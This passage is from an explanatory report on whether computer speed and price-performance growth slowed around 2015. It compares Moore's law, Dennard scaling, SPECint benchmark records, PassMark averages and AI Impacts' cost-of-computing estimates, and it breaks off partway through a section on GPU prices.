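# Whether the slowdown in computer and smartphone progress around 2015 was a real trend

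## What was said to have slowed, and how computer speed is measured

For several decades computer speed grew exponentially, multiplying by a roughly constant factor every year, so a machine a few years old was slow beside a new one. Around 2015 many engineers, economists and ordinary users said that this had ended. Some meant that a new laptop no longer felt faster than the one it replaced. Others meant that chip makers were behind schedule, or that the amount of computing a dollar could buy was growing more slowly. People soon made similar complaints about smartphones. These claims concern different quantities, which need not slow together, so whether the slowdown was real depends on which quantity the speaker was measuring.

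### The complaints

In September 2015 Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, declared Moore's law broken. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (microscopic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Hackaday put the end "sometime around 2005", a decade before the slowdown this report examines. Its main evidence came from the National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011), an appendix to a US committee report, which found that speed improved more slowly after 2004 and that clock frequency stalled. Hackaday then compared Intel's Core i7 processors and reported "no change from 2005 through 2015". That phrase is imprecise, because Intel sold no Core i7 before 2008 and the words could mean either that speed stood still or that the slow trend continued.

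Hackaday also cited manufacturing delays at Intel, which had refreshed an old design in 2014 because its next generation was late, and had just postponed the generation it planned for 2016. Hackaday concluded from this that transistor counts could no longer double every two years, though a few lines later it conceded that the doubling time had only stretched to three. Readers objected in the comments that transistor counts had stayed on their trend line right through 2005. They also pointed out, correctly, that Moore had never promised anything about clock speed.

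Better-known outlets reported something similar. John Markoff wrote in the New York Times that same month that chip speeds had stopped rising almost a decade earlier and that new generations of chips would now arrive every two and a half to three years, according to Electronic Design's *Is Moore's Law ready for membership in AARP?* (2015). In February 2016, Nature reported that the semiconductor industry's own roadmap would for the first time acknowledge that Moore's law was nearing its end. HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore's Law* (2016) described the story as interesting but not startlingly new.

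Users judged progress by their own computers. The 8-Bit Guy, who makes videos about old computers, had got by comfortably on a ten-year-old Apple laptop and wondered whether progress was slowing down. PC Perspective's *Are Computers Still Getting Faster?* replied in January 2016 that makers of CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most software, had spent five to ten years working more on lower power use than on speed. It said that GPUs, chips with thousands of small arithmetic units built for graphics, were still getting faster. One reader added that the biggest improvement he had noticed came from solid-state drives, which don't involve a faster processor.

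Nearly four years later, in November 2019, the programmer Tom MacWright wrote in *Something is wrong with computers* that the computers people use every day had "either stalled or declined in the past five years". By his figures, the clock speed, memory and storage of MacBooks had not increased since 2013. The memory figure needs care, since his chart stops at 16 gigabytes and Apple sold the laptop he was criticizing with up to 64. He conceded that processors had gained cores, but thought this did little for the large amount of software that runs on only one.

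The claim about phones was softer. In April 2016, Alex Cranz wrote in Gizmodo's *We've Reached Peak Smartphone* that each new model was "merely a marginal improvement" on the last. The New Zealand journalist Bill Bennett dated the plateau to 2014 and the iPhone 6. He granted that processors had become faster since, but said the extra speed changed little in the real world. In March 2017, the analyst Benedict Evans described an ordinary product cycle in *The end of smartphone innovation*, in which improvement starts slowly, speeds up, and then becomes hard to perceive once the big problems are solved. He thought the PC had been flat for years and the phone was beginning to follow. All three were writing about how useful or exciting a phone was, so a phone's processor could double in speed without proving any of them wrong.

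### Transistor count and Moore's law

These complaints involve five different quantities: transistor count, clock speed, single-thread performance, throughput and price-performance. Hackaday used "Moore's law" to cover several of them, though the term properly refers only to transistor count.

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, started from the cost of each component. Putting more components on one piece of silicon lowers that cost, because they share the silicon and its package, but past a certain number too many chips come out faulty and the cost per component rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the number with the lowest cost per component at 50, observed that it was doubling every year, and projected 65,000 by 1975. He based the projection on just five data points, according to the Computer History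 Museum's *1965*. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Moore's law doesn't predict that a program will run faster. But its meaning "has changed repeatedly over the years", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, and for a long time using it as shorthand for speed did little harm, because speed and transistor count rose together.

### Clock speed and Dennard scaling

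They rose together because of a second rule. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor goes through per second, which is three billion for a 3-gigahertz chip. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when an engineer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ and lowers the voltage by the same factor. The current also falls by a factor of κ, and the circuit switches κ times faster. Power is voltage times current, so each circuit uses κ² times less power. It also takes up κ² times less area, so a square millimeter of chip gives off as much heat as before, even though it holds more circuits and they switch faster.

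In practice κ was about 1.4 per generation of chips, as the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) explains, which means twice as many circuits running 1.4 times as fast on the same power. The council writes the heat per unit of area as a product of four terms: circuits per area, the electrical capacitance of each circuit, the clock rate, and the square of the voltage. Under Dennard's rule that product is

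κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ)² = 1.

If the voltage cannot fall any further, the last term drops out, the product becomes κ², and heat per unit of area doubles with each generation. Dennard scaling failed between about 2004 and 2007, and after that designers could keep adding transistors but could not keep raising clock speeds along with them. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. Over shorter periods, though, transistor counts can keep growing without it. Stalled clock speeds in 2005 are therefore not evidence that transistor counts stalled that year, though Hackaday drew that inference.

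### Single-thread performance

Single-thread performance is how fast a processor finishes one task that can't be split among several cores. A core is a complete processor, and modern chips have several. In 2011, the National Research Council's committee used "computer performance" to mean single-thread performance, which comes closest to what a person feels while waiting for one program to respond.

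The University of North Dakota's *SPEC CPU Benchmark* gives the time a program takes as the product of three numbers: how many instructions it contains, how many clock cycles each instruction needs on average, and how long a cycle lasts. Clock speed determines only the last of these. On a 3-gigahertz chip, a program of ten billion instructions takes 3.3 seconds at one cycle per instruction. With a better design that completes two instructions per cycle, it takes 1.7 seconds at the same clock speed. MacWright's flat line for clock speed therefore does not show whether MacBooks became faster.

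Most researchers measure computer speed directly with tests from SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, a non-profit founded in 1988. SPEC publishes sets of programs taken mostly from real applications, and computer makers report how long their machines take to run them. A program's "speed" score is the time a fixed reference machine took to run it divided by the time the tested machine took. SPEC (2024) gives the example of a program from its 2017 set that took 1,775 seconds on the reference machine and 354 on a newer one, for a score of 5.0. The score for a whole set is the geometric mean of its programs' scores.

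These scores are hard to compare over long periods for two reasons. First, a higher "speed" score may come partly from extra cores. The 2017 set allows the tester to spread a program over several cores even in a "speed" run, and SPEC (2026) lists more parallelism in the speed programs as a new feature of the set released in May 2026. Second, scores from different sets can't be converted into one another. SPEC states that no formula links its 2017 and 2026 results, so anyone who draws a single line from 1989 to today has to combine several sets and make assumptions wherever one set replaces another.

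### Throughput and Amdahl's law

Throughput is how much work a machine finishes per unit of time when it runs many tasks at once. SPEC calls this "rate". The tester runs several copies of a program at once, divides the reference machine's time for one copy by the tested machine's time for all of them, and multiplies the result by the number of copies. In SPEC's example, a machine ran eight copies in 542 seconds, where the reference machine had needed 1,592 seconds for one, and it scored 23.5. Each copy ran only 2.9 times as fast as on the reference machine. A data center that serves thousands of customers benefits from the full increase in throughput, but someone waiting for one job sees only the 2.9-fold speedup.

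Extra cores can speed up a single program too, if its work divides. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, gave the limit. Let p be the share of the original running time that the programmer can divide among n cores. The remaining share, 1 − p, has to run serially, one step after another, and takes as long as ever. The divisible part takes p/n. Hence

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

With p = 0.9 and 16 cores, the new running time is 0.1 + 0.056 = 0.156 of the old one, so the program runs 6.4 times as fast. With 64 cores it runs 8.8 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed 10, because the serial tenth of the work takes the same time on any number of cores. If only half the work can be divided among cores, 16 cores give a speedup of 1.9.

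The formula leaves out the time cores lose coordinating with one another, so real programs speed up somewhat less than it predicts. It still helps explain why MacWright and PC Perspective judged progress so differently. MacWright had in mind programs with a low p, which gain little speed from more cores. PC Perspective was discussing graphics, where the same operation applies to millions of pixels and p is close to 1. For that kind of work, PC Perspective noted, a designer can increase speed by adding more copies of the same block of circuits, which is easier than making one core faster.

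### Price-performance

Price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. It can improve while the fastest machine on the market gets no faster, if makers sell the same speed for less, and it can get worse while chips improve, if demand pushes up prices. It also depends on whether a researcher measures speed as single-thread performance, throughput or raw arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* estimates that the price of computing used to fall tenfold in about four years, but that by 2017 a tenfold fall took about twelve.

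### Converting growth rates

Writers on the subject state growth in at least four ways, and the same trend can sound brisk in one and feeble in another. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year (g = 0.23 for 23 percent), then

- its doubling time in years is log 2 / log(1 + g);
- the time it takes to grow tenfold is 1 / log₁₀(1 + g);
- its slope in base-10 logarithms, the form in which many regressions report it, is log₁₀(1 + g) per year.

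The rates in the table are roughly those that the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson give for successive periods of processor history, except for 41 percent a year, which amounts to doubling every two years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Slope (log₁₀ per year) | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.7 years | 5.5 years | 0.182 | 66 times |
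| 41% | 2 years | 6.6 years | 0.151 | 32 times |
| 23% | 3.3 years | 11 years | 0.090 | 8 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 24 years | 0.041 | 2.6 times |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 67 years | 0.015 | 1.4 times |

A page hosted by CWI (2016), the Dutch research center for mathematics and computer science, gives Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, or 59 percent a year. That is about a 100-fold increase over a decade, compared with 32-fold for a doubling every two years. Chips that doubled exactly every two years would therefore fall short of the 18-month version by a factor of about three after a decade.

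The growth rates in the table also help explain why people keep using ten-year-old laptops. When speed grew 52 percent a year, someone who replaced a computer after four years got one 5.3 times as fast. At 10 percent a year, the new computer is 1.5 times as fast, and at 3.5 percent it is only 1.15 times as fast, which few people would notice. Patterson told engineers in 2018 that people used to throw out working desktops because a friend's new one was so much faster, according to Slashdot's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018).

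On a chart with an ordinary vertical axis, every exponential curve seems to have a "knee" where growth suddenly speeds up, which CWI's page rightly describes as an artifact of the scale. Researchers therefore plot speed on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the speed by ten. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a slowdown appears as a bend toward the horizontal. A break is a point in time when the growth rate changes.

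### Four questions for every record

Growth of 10 percent a year after decades of 50 percent is a large slowdown but far from a halt. The comparison is valid only if both rates measure the same quantity.

Hackaday dated the slowdown to 2005, MacWright to 2013 and Bennett to 2014, though all three were writing between 2015 and 2019. People may notice a slowdown years after it begins, since someone who buys a laptop every four or five years needs a purchase or two to see the difference.

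A delay at one factory can slow measured progress for a few years, and during those years it looks the same as a permanent slowdown. In 2011 the National Research Council's committee considered whether the poor results since 2004 were an anomaly. It decided they were not, mainly because of what manufacturers told it about their plans. Data from later years are a better test of whether the slower pace lasted.

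A record of programs that run on one core is good evidence about such programs, but it may be no guide at all to other kinds of computing, such as work that is divided among thousands of arithmetic units.

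## Benchmark records of single-thread speed

The best evidence that computers stopped getting much faster comes from SPECint, the integer half of SPEC's test sets. Its programs do little decimal arithmetic and have included compilers, file compressors, a chess engine and a Python interpreter, so they resemble everyday software more than SPEC's scientific programs do. The computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson used SPECint scores to show that annual growth fell from 52 percent before 2003 to between 3 and 4 percent after 2015. The second figure rested on two or three years of data, and they have since raised it to 9 percent.

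### How SPECint scores become one series

SPEC issued its sets of benchmark programs in 1989, 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006, 2017 and 2026. It has to keep replacing them, partly because a program that took minutes on an old workstation finishes too quickly on a new one to be timed reliably. Of the 82 integer and scientific programs in the six sets up to 2017, only six appeared in three or more, according to *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), the opening chapter of the sixth edition of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook. Because the programs change, scores from different sets are on different scales.

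Researchers join the benchmark sets through machines that have a score on both. If one such machine scored 40 on the old set and 5 on the new one, multiplying every new score by 8 puts all the machines on one scale. Hennessy and Patterson chain several such factors and give each score as a multiple of the speed of the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s.

Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, fits a curve instead of using a single factor. For The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance*, he took 780 systems with scores on both the 2006 and the 2017 set and found

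2017 score = 0.15 × (2006 score)^0.94.

A score of 40 on the older set converts to 4.8 on the newer one, and 80 converts to 9.2. Doubling the old score therefore multiplies the new one by only 1.92, so growth of 12 percent a year on the old scale is about 11 percent on the new.

Errors in joining the benchmark sets matter most over short periods. If a conversion factor is 5 percent too low, it takes 5 percent off the total growth over any period that spans the change of sets. This lowers annual growth by less than 0.2 percentage points over thirty years, but by about 1.7 points over three years, which is half of a 3.5 percent growth rate.

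The scores also depend on memory and the compiler, by SPEC's design. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions for the processor, so a better compiler can raise the score of an unchanged chip. To limit this effect, SPEC publishes "base" scores, which restrict the compiler settings testers may use, alongside "peak" scores, which allow more freedom. Hennessy and Patterson plot base scores.

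The next link, from SPEC's 2017 benchmark set to the 2026 set released in May, should be easy to make. Three months after the release, SPEC began requiring anyone who submitted a 2017 result to submit a 2026 result with it, and after six months it stopped accepting 2017 results. Machines with 2017 results submitted between August and November 2026 therefore have scores on both sets. A "rate" run with one copy of each program would measure single-thread performance more cleanly than a "speed" run, because SPEC allows each copy only one thread.

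### Hennessy and Patterson's phases

*A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) divides the curve of the fastest scores into five phases and labels the last one "End of the Line", with growth of 3 percent a year. It dates the phase of fastest growth from 1986 to about 2002, but readers must estimate the later boundaries from the graph. The sixth edition of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook gives exact years and a slightly higher growth rate for the last phase. The end date of 2018 comes from conference slides by Thompson (2020), who used the same phases and put growth in the last one at 4 percent a year.

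| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | 5 times |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | 1,200 times |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | 5 times |
| 2011–2015 | just under 12% | 6 years | 1.6 times |
| 2015–2018 | 3.5% | 20 years | 1.1 times |

The last two columns are calculated from the growth rates. Multiplying the speed increases over the first four periods makes the fastest processor of 2015 about 50,000 times as fast as the VAX.

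The curve has three breaks, and which one was the worst depends on the measure. The largest drop in percentage points came in 2003, when growth fell from 52 to 23 percent. The largest proportional drop in the curve's slope on a logarithmic chart came in 2015. The 2003 break halved that slope, the 2011 break nearly halved it again, and the 2015 break cut what remained by 70 percent. The chart can therefore be used to support a claim that progress collapsed in either 2003 or 2015.

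The evidence for the last break was much thinner than for the first. The period of 52 percent annual growth covers 17 years and machines from half a dozen makers. Hennessy and Patterson had too few results from SPEC's 2017 benchmark set to plot any in the sixth edition, so their 3.5 percent figure describes the fastest machines of about two years. The 3 percent figure in the abstract of their June 2018 Turing lecture (SIGARCH 2018) covers a single year. One new chip can greatly change a rate measured over so short a time. If a chip 15 percent faster than the record had appeared in 2019, average growth since 2015 would have risen from 3.5 to 6.3 percent a year.

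### Compilers that use several cores

Hennessy and Patterson themselves point out a second difficulty with the curve. Since 2007, the fastest SPECint results have come from compilers that parallelize code automatically, so these scores no longer measure only single-thread performance. Such a compiler looks for loops in which no pass depends on the result of another and divides the passes among the cores. SPEC permits this as long as the tester declares it.

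A single program can distort the overall score. The 2006 integer set has twelve programs, and its overall score is the geometric mean of their scores. If a compiler makes one program ten times as fast by spreading it over several cores, and the other eleven don't change, the overall score rises by 21 percent (a factor of 10^(1/12)). Something close to this happened with libquantum, a simulation of a quantum computer, on which some machines scored far higher than on any other program in the set.

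In *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (February 2012), the programmer Jeff Preshing tried to remove the distortion that automatic parallelization caused in SPEC results. He had found only two estimates of how fast single-thread performance was growing, and both seemed low to him. Bill Dally of Nvidia put the growth at about 5 percent a year, and a chart by Chuck Moore of AMD suggested that performance had begun to fall. Preshing downloaded 5,052 integer results for 715 processor models, covering 17 years and three sets of SPEC benchmarks. Discarding every result that used automatic parallelization would have left him with none for Intel's Core i3, i5 and i7, so he dropped the six programs that gained most from it and took the geometric mean of the rest.

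Preshing estimated that mainstream processors became 28 times as fast between 1996 and 2004, and 4.6 times as fast in the next eight years. That is growth of 52 and 21 percent a year, almost exactly Hennessy and Patterson's rates for the same periods. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Preshing drew his trend line by eye through the Pentium, PowerPC, Athlon and Core processors. But two machines near the line show a similar growth rate for the later period. A Pentium 4 from February 2004 scored 8.1 at 3.2 gigahertz, and a Pentium G850 from June 2011 scored 31.7 at 2.9 gigahertz. The newer chip was 3.9 times as fast despite its slower clock, an increase of 20 percent a year.

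Preshing also checked how keeping the six programs would have changed the results. Scores on the 2006 set would have risen by up to 25 percent, but the conversion factors for the older sets would have risen too, leaving the trend roughly the same. Automatic parallelization therefore can't explain the break of 2003, and the growth of about 20 percent a year that followed was real.

The 2011 break is more doubtful evidence about single-thread performance. Hennessy and Patterson attribute it partly to Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra cores can speed up one program. That explanation makes sense only if extra cores had been raising the scores before 2011. If they had, some of the slowdown measured after that year may have been the end of easy gains from parallelization, and single-core speed may have changed less abruptly than the curve suggests. Preshing's data end too early to settle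 this.

### Why the average system gives a different rate

In March 2026 Jones fitted a separate regression line to the results for each SPECint set. In The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* he gives a growth rate for each set's lifetime, to which the table adds the doubling time it implies:

| SPECint set, by Jones's start year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
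|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 26.2% | 3.0 years |
| 1995 | 25.9% | 3.0 years |
| 2000 | 14.2% | 5.2 years |
| 2007 | 13.9% | 5.3 years |
| 2017 | 10.5% | 6.9 years |

Growth also slows in this table, but there is no drop around 2015 comparable to the fall from 12 to 3.5 percent. Jones dates the main change to about 2007 and the end of Dennard scaling, though most of the decline in his table appears in the benchmark set that SPEC introduced in 2000. Because each rate covers a set's whole lifetime, it could also mask two or three poor years. The table is therefore good evidence against a lasting collapse after 2015 but weaker evidence against a brief one.

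Jones disagrees with Hennessy and Patterson mainly because they measure different machines. Hennessy and Patterson track the record score, while Jones tracks the average of all the systems that makers submitted. For example, a company might sell a fast chip scoring 100 and a cheap one scoring 50. Three years later, the fast chip still scores 100, but the cheap one has gained some of its features and scores 70. The record has not changed, while the average has risen from 75 to 85, or 4 percent a year. In the 1990s, by contrast, the record grew twice as fast as Jones's average.

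A changing mix of machines probably explains much of that earlier gap. By Jones's estimate, the average system of 2025 was a little over 100 times as fast as that of 1992. Preshing's mainstream processors became about 129 times as fast (28 × 4.6) in the 16 years to 2012, though both men used SPEC's integer scores. In the 1990s, many of the systems in SPEC's files were workstations costing $10,000 or more, which were much faster than ordinary PCs. Today the files consist almost entirely of servers, whose cores often run slower than a good desktop's so that dozens of them can share one chip. Of the 9,161 results on the 2017 set that Jones had examined a year earlier, all but 88 came from Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC families, which are mainly server chips. Jones describes his systems as desktops, but an average that starts with expensive workstations and ends with servers will understate how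 much faster desktops became.

Jones used a regression on the same 9,161 results to estimate how much each feature of a system affected its score, including clock speed, which MacWright complained had stopped rising. Going from the slowest clock in the sample, 1.7 gigahertz, to the fastest, 4.7, raised the score by only about 22 percent. Going from the lowest memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the processor, to the highest roughly doubled the score. Newer systems tend to have faster memory along with other improvements, so some of the gain attributed to memory may come from better processor designs.

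### The projection of 2018 against later results

In their 2019 article, Hennessy and Patterson described a slowdown and made a forecast that can be checked against later results. They called it "highly unlikely" that designers could sustain significant gains in general-purpose processors, and expected inefficiency to limit growth to "only a few percent per year".

In November 2025, Hennessy and Patterson published a new edition of their textbook, *Computer Architecture*, with a third author, Christos Kozyrakis (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025). Its opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), has the same chart with scores up to about 2022. The growth rates for 1986 to 2015 are unchanged, but the rate since 2015 is now given as 9 percent a year, a doubling every eight years, up from 3.5 percent in the sixth edition, a doubling every twenty.

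The highest score on the new chart is 88,833 times that of the VAX. Growth of 3.5 percent a year from about 50,000 in 2015 would have brought the record to only about 63,000 by 2022. The actual record was 40 percent higher. In the earlier edition, the record grew by just 11 percent in total between 2015 and 2018, so most of the gain must have come afterward, at roughly 13 percent a year between 2018 and 2022. That rate is slightly higher than in the phase before the supposed end of the line.

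The next table shows how far apart the different rates lead. It starts from a speed of 1 in 2018.

| Year | 3.5% a year (projection) | 9% a year (seventh edition) | 10.5% a year (Jones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| 2025 | 1.27 | 1.83 | 2.01 |
| 2026 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.22 |

Hennessy and his co-authors' scores end around 2022 and Jones's estimate ends in 2025, so the last row assumes that both trends continued. One of Jones's readers gave a similar figure in March 2025. In his experience, a high-end PC had about twice the performance of one bought seven years earlier, whereas doubling had taken two years from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s.

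Like the earlier scores, these later ones may include gains from extra cores. The record holders around 2015 had four cores, and the latest ones on the new chart have eight. Part of the improvement doesn't depend on cores, though. The top clock speed of the record holders rose from 4.2 to 5.1 gigahertz, or 21 percent. The projected growth between 2015 and 2022 was only 27 percent, so a small improvement in the design of each core would have been enough to match it. Programs seldom speed up in full proportion to the clock, because a faster core spends more of its cycles waiting for memory. Even so, single-thread performance is unlikely to have grown as slowly as the projection implied. How much faster it grew is less certain, and 9 percent may be too high for a single core.

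The forecast of near-stagnation was wrong, but growth of 9 percent a year is still a sixth of the rate in the 1990s and less than half the rate from 2003 to 2011.

### How much of the low was Intel's

If single-thread speed improved unusually slowly from 2015 to 2018, Intel is a likely cause. A curve of record scores depends on whichever company holds the record, and Intel had held it since the second half of the 2000s. In Hennessy and Patterson's chart, the earlier record holders include Digital's Alpha processors, IBM's Power4 and AMD's Athlon, but every later machine uses an Intel processor. In 2012, Preshing credited Intel with the largest gains in single-thread performance since 2004, while AMD had openly designed its newest processors for work that divides among many threads. With Intel's main rival pursuing a different goal, any trouble at Intel would show up as a slowdown of the whole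 field.

Intel's delays in moving to its next manufacturing process left it selling variants of the same core design for several years. This fits the chart, where the top chips from around 2015 to 2017 were all four-core Core i7s whose top clock speed rose from 4.2 to 4.5 gigahertz. That 7 percent rise happens to equal two years of growth at 3.5 percent. The record started rising again with Intel's next chips, which had six and then eight cores and reached 4.7, 5.0 and then 5.1 gigahertz. Intel's stall was therefore temporary, and the sixth edition recorded it at its worst point.

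The evidence on AMD and Apple is less direct. AMD began competing at the high end again in 2017. Its EPYC chips supply 16 percent of the results on the 2017 set in Jones's sample, where speed grew 10.5 percent a year, but that doesn't show how much of the growth came from AMD. Apple isn't among the record holders, although the seventh edition uses its M2 processor in a comparison of transistor counts. Yet Apple has been a serious contender in single-thread performance since it put its own processors into Macs in 2020. When the M6 came out in September 2026, the German site ComputerBase reported that the chip's fastest core had once again beaten every competitor's. If Apple's cores were the fastest on the market for some of these years, a record made up of Intel machines is too low, and its growth rate may be too low as well.

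Intel's stall can explain why annual growth fell from 12 percent to 3.5 percent, but not the much larger fall from 52 percent to 12, which began while Intel was still improving its chips steadily and AMD was a close competitor. After the stall ended and competition resumed, growth returned only to about its 2011 to 2015 rate, far below the earlier 52 percent.

### PassMark and the computers people own

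SPEC's files cover machines that makers chose to test. PassMark, an Australian software company, collects scores from people who run its benchmark on their own computers, and has published yearly averages since 2004. Its main score, the CPU Mark, combines eight tests and rises with extra cores, so it mostly measures throughput. The averages that made news in 2025 were CPU Marks. PassMark also has a separate single-thread test, which covers decimal arithmetic, sorting text and compressing data, and has recorded those scores since 2012.

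Those averages had risen every year for two decades, though in some years only just: laptops gained 0.5 percent between 2019 and 2020. In 2024 the average desktop score rose 9.5 percent and the average laptop score 13.9 percent, according to TechSpot (2025). Club386's *Average CPU performance falls for first time in over 20 years* (2025) attributes the large gains between 2018 and 2023 partly to competition between AMD and Intel. Then, in February 2025, PassMark reported that the averages for the new year were lower than those for the year before. Tom's Hardware's *PassMark sees the first yearly drop in average CPU performance* (2025) gives the figures:

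| | Average, 2024 | Results, 2024 | Average, early 2025 | Results, early 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops | 26,436 | 186,053 | 26,311 | 47,810 | −0.5% |
| Laptops | 14,632 | 101,316 | 14,130 | 25,541 | −3.4% |

PassMark said it didn't know the reason, but wondered whether people were buying cheaper or less power-hungry machines, or whether Windows 11 and preinstalled software were slowing computers down. TechSpot favored a more pessimistic explanation, that Intel's and AMD's processors might have reached a plateau. The average is consistent with any of these explanations. If thousands of people with cheap laptops run the test, the average falls even though every processor on sale is as fast as before.

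The comparison also set the first month and a half of 2025 against the whole of 2024, as Notebookcheck's *New AMD and Intel chips fail to prevent first-time CPU performance stagnation* (2025) pointed out. PassMark warns in *Year on Year Performance* (2024) that the figure for a new year is less accurate in its first days or weeks, although the company said it couldn't remember such a dip in earlier years. PassMark had also collected a quarter of 2024's total number of results in about an eighth of the time, so either many more people than usual ran the test that winter or the company removes some results later. In both cases, the two samples may differ in more than their dates.

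Changes to PassMark's tests and to the range of computers in its chart complicate longer comparisons. In March 2020 the company changed several tests, partly to use instructions that only newer processors have, as it explains in *Why do results from PerformanceTest V10 differ from previous releases?* Until 2021 the chart covered only Windows computers with x86 processors, the kind that Intel and AMD make. That year PassMark added ARM processors, which include Apple's, and standardized its tests across operating systems. A jump in the average around those years may therefore come partly from the new tests and the new machines.

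PassMark's chart of the top processors needs even more careful interpretation. The best desktop score rose by 58.6 percent in 2023, when AMD released the Threadripper PRO 7995WX, a 96-core chip for expensive workstations, and then hardly changed for two years. Earlier jumps of 72 and 96 percent also came from chips with unusually many cores. Few people own such chips, and a program that runs on a single core would barely benefit from the extra cores. Neither these jumps nor the flat stretches after them are good evidence of how single-thread performance changed.

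## Regressions on the price of computing

SPEC and PassMark averages leave out price, so they don't show the gain when the same speed becomes cheaper. AI forecasters and economists have both measured price-performance, which includes that gain, and found slower growth in the 2010s than in the 1990s. In most of their data, the slowdown began before 2015. The one regression with a break in 2015 shows slower progress after that year, but its results change considerably when the break is moved.

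### From four years to twelve

People who forecast AI often assume that hardware will keep getting cheaper at its usual rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, has checked this assumption several times. Its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) gives that rate as a tenfold increase in computing power per dollar about every four years over the previous quarter century, or 78 percent a year.

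That was a fast period by historical standards. The economist William Nordhaus had found growth of about 80 percent a year after 1980 but less than 30 percent in the 1960s and 1970s. Using a different dataset, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that a tenfold gain had taken 5.6 years on average since 1940 for instructions per second, and 7.7 years for arithmetic on decimal numbers. A slowdown looks about twice as severe against the four-year baseline as against the 7.7-year one.

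AI Impacts first published the page in March 2015. The page now also gives a slower recent pace, a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, but AI Impacts must have added that estimate later because it uses data from about 2011 to 2017.

The slower estimate comes from AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017). Its researchers tracked only GPUs because they found that GPUs offered much cheaper arithmetic than CPUs, supercomputers or rented cloud machines. They first measured the trend using launch prices and theoretical peak speeds from Wikipedia, which gave the range of 10 to 16 years. They then measured it using archived copies of PassMark's list of the best-value GPUs. The very cheapest entries came and went erratically, so they followed the 95th percentile of the top 50. Its score per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold in about 12 years.

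In November 2017, Katja Grace of AI Impacts based the group's estimate of about twelve years on these two trends. The estimate implied that annual growth had fallen from 78 to 21 percent. She thought a difference in measures could explain the gap, but probably didn't.

She also called the investigation "cursed", with good reason. In April 2015, the lowest price AI Impacts could find for a billion operations per second was about $3. The lowest in its 2017 data was $0.03. If both were right, computing became a hundred times cheaper in two and a half years, while it was supposed to be stagnating. AI Impacts (2018) concluded from other records that prices in 2015 had been well below $3. The researchers also warned that in their 2017 study they had looked for mistakes mainly when a result seemed unbelievable, so any remaining errors probably favored results they expected.

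Neither series slowed further between 2011 and 2017. The PassMark series followed an exponential curve quite closely, without the bend we would expect if 2015 had been a turning point for the price of GPU computing. Progress was already slow when the data began. A break in 2015 is therefore unlikely for GPUs, but the data don't show when the slowdown started, because the older, faster trend came mostly from CPUs. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber's CPU figures, which AI Impacts also used, still show a tenfold gain every four years between 2000 and 2014, though with a sharp decline in the last few years. Similarly, storage prices had long fallen tenfold about every 4.6 years, but AI Impacts (2015) found in July 2015 that they had barely fallen since 2011.

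### CPUs per dollar since 2006

A series of only CPUs avoids the change from one type of chip to another. Bergal, in *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price*, matched processors' launch prices with their multi-core scores on Geekbench, a commercial benchmark for phones and computers. She fitted a trend to the 95th percentile of score per dollar in each year from 2006 to 2020, and found growth of about 16 percent a year, a rate equivalent to tenfold every 16 years. All the scores came from Geekbench 5, so she did not have to join results from different versions of the test, as researchers who use SPEC must.

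On this measure too, slow growth began well before 2015. But 16 percent is an average over fourteen years, and Bergal found that a straight line fit the data about as well as an exponential curve. Exponential growth of 16 percent a year multiplies score per dollar by eight in fourteen years. A straight line between the same two points rises by half the starting value every year, so its growth rate falls from 50 percent in the first year to 9 percent in the tenth and 7 percent in the last. Bergal chose the exponential because computing prices have usually followed one. Her data fit either a steady growth rate since 2006 or a gradual slowdown throughout the period, but neither curve has a sudden turn in 2015.

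### GPU prices and types of arithmetic

Bergal was also the main author of AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), which improved on the 2017 study by using 38,138 retail asking prices for 352 GPUs. Her estimates depend heavily on the type of arithmetic. A GPU can store each number in 32 bits (single precision) or 16 bits (half precision). Half precision is less exact but accurate enough for much of AI. Some newer GPUs also have circuits for "fused multiply-add", which multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, an operation that neural networks perform constantly.

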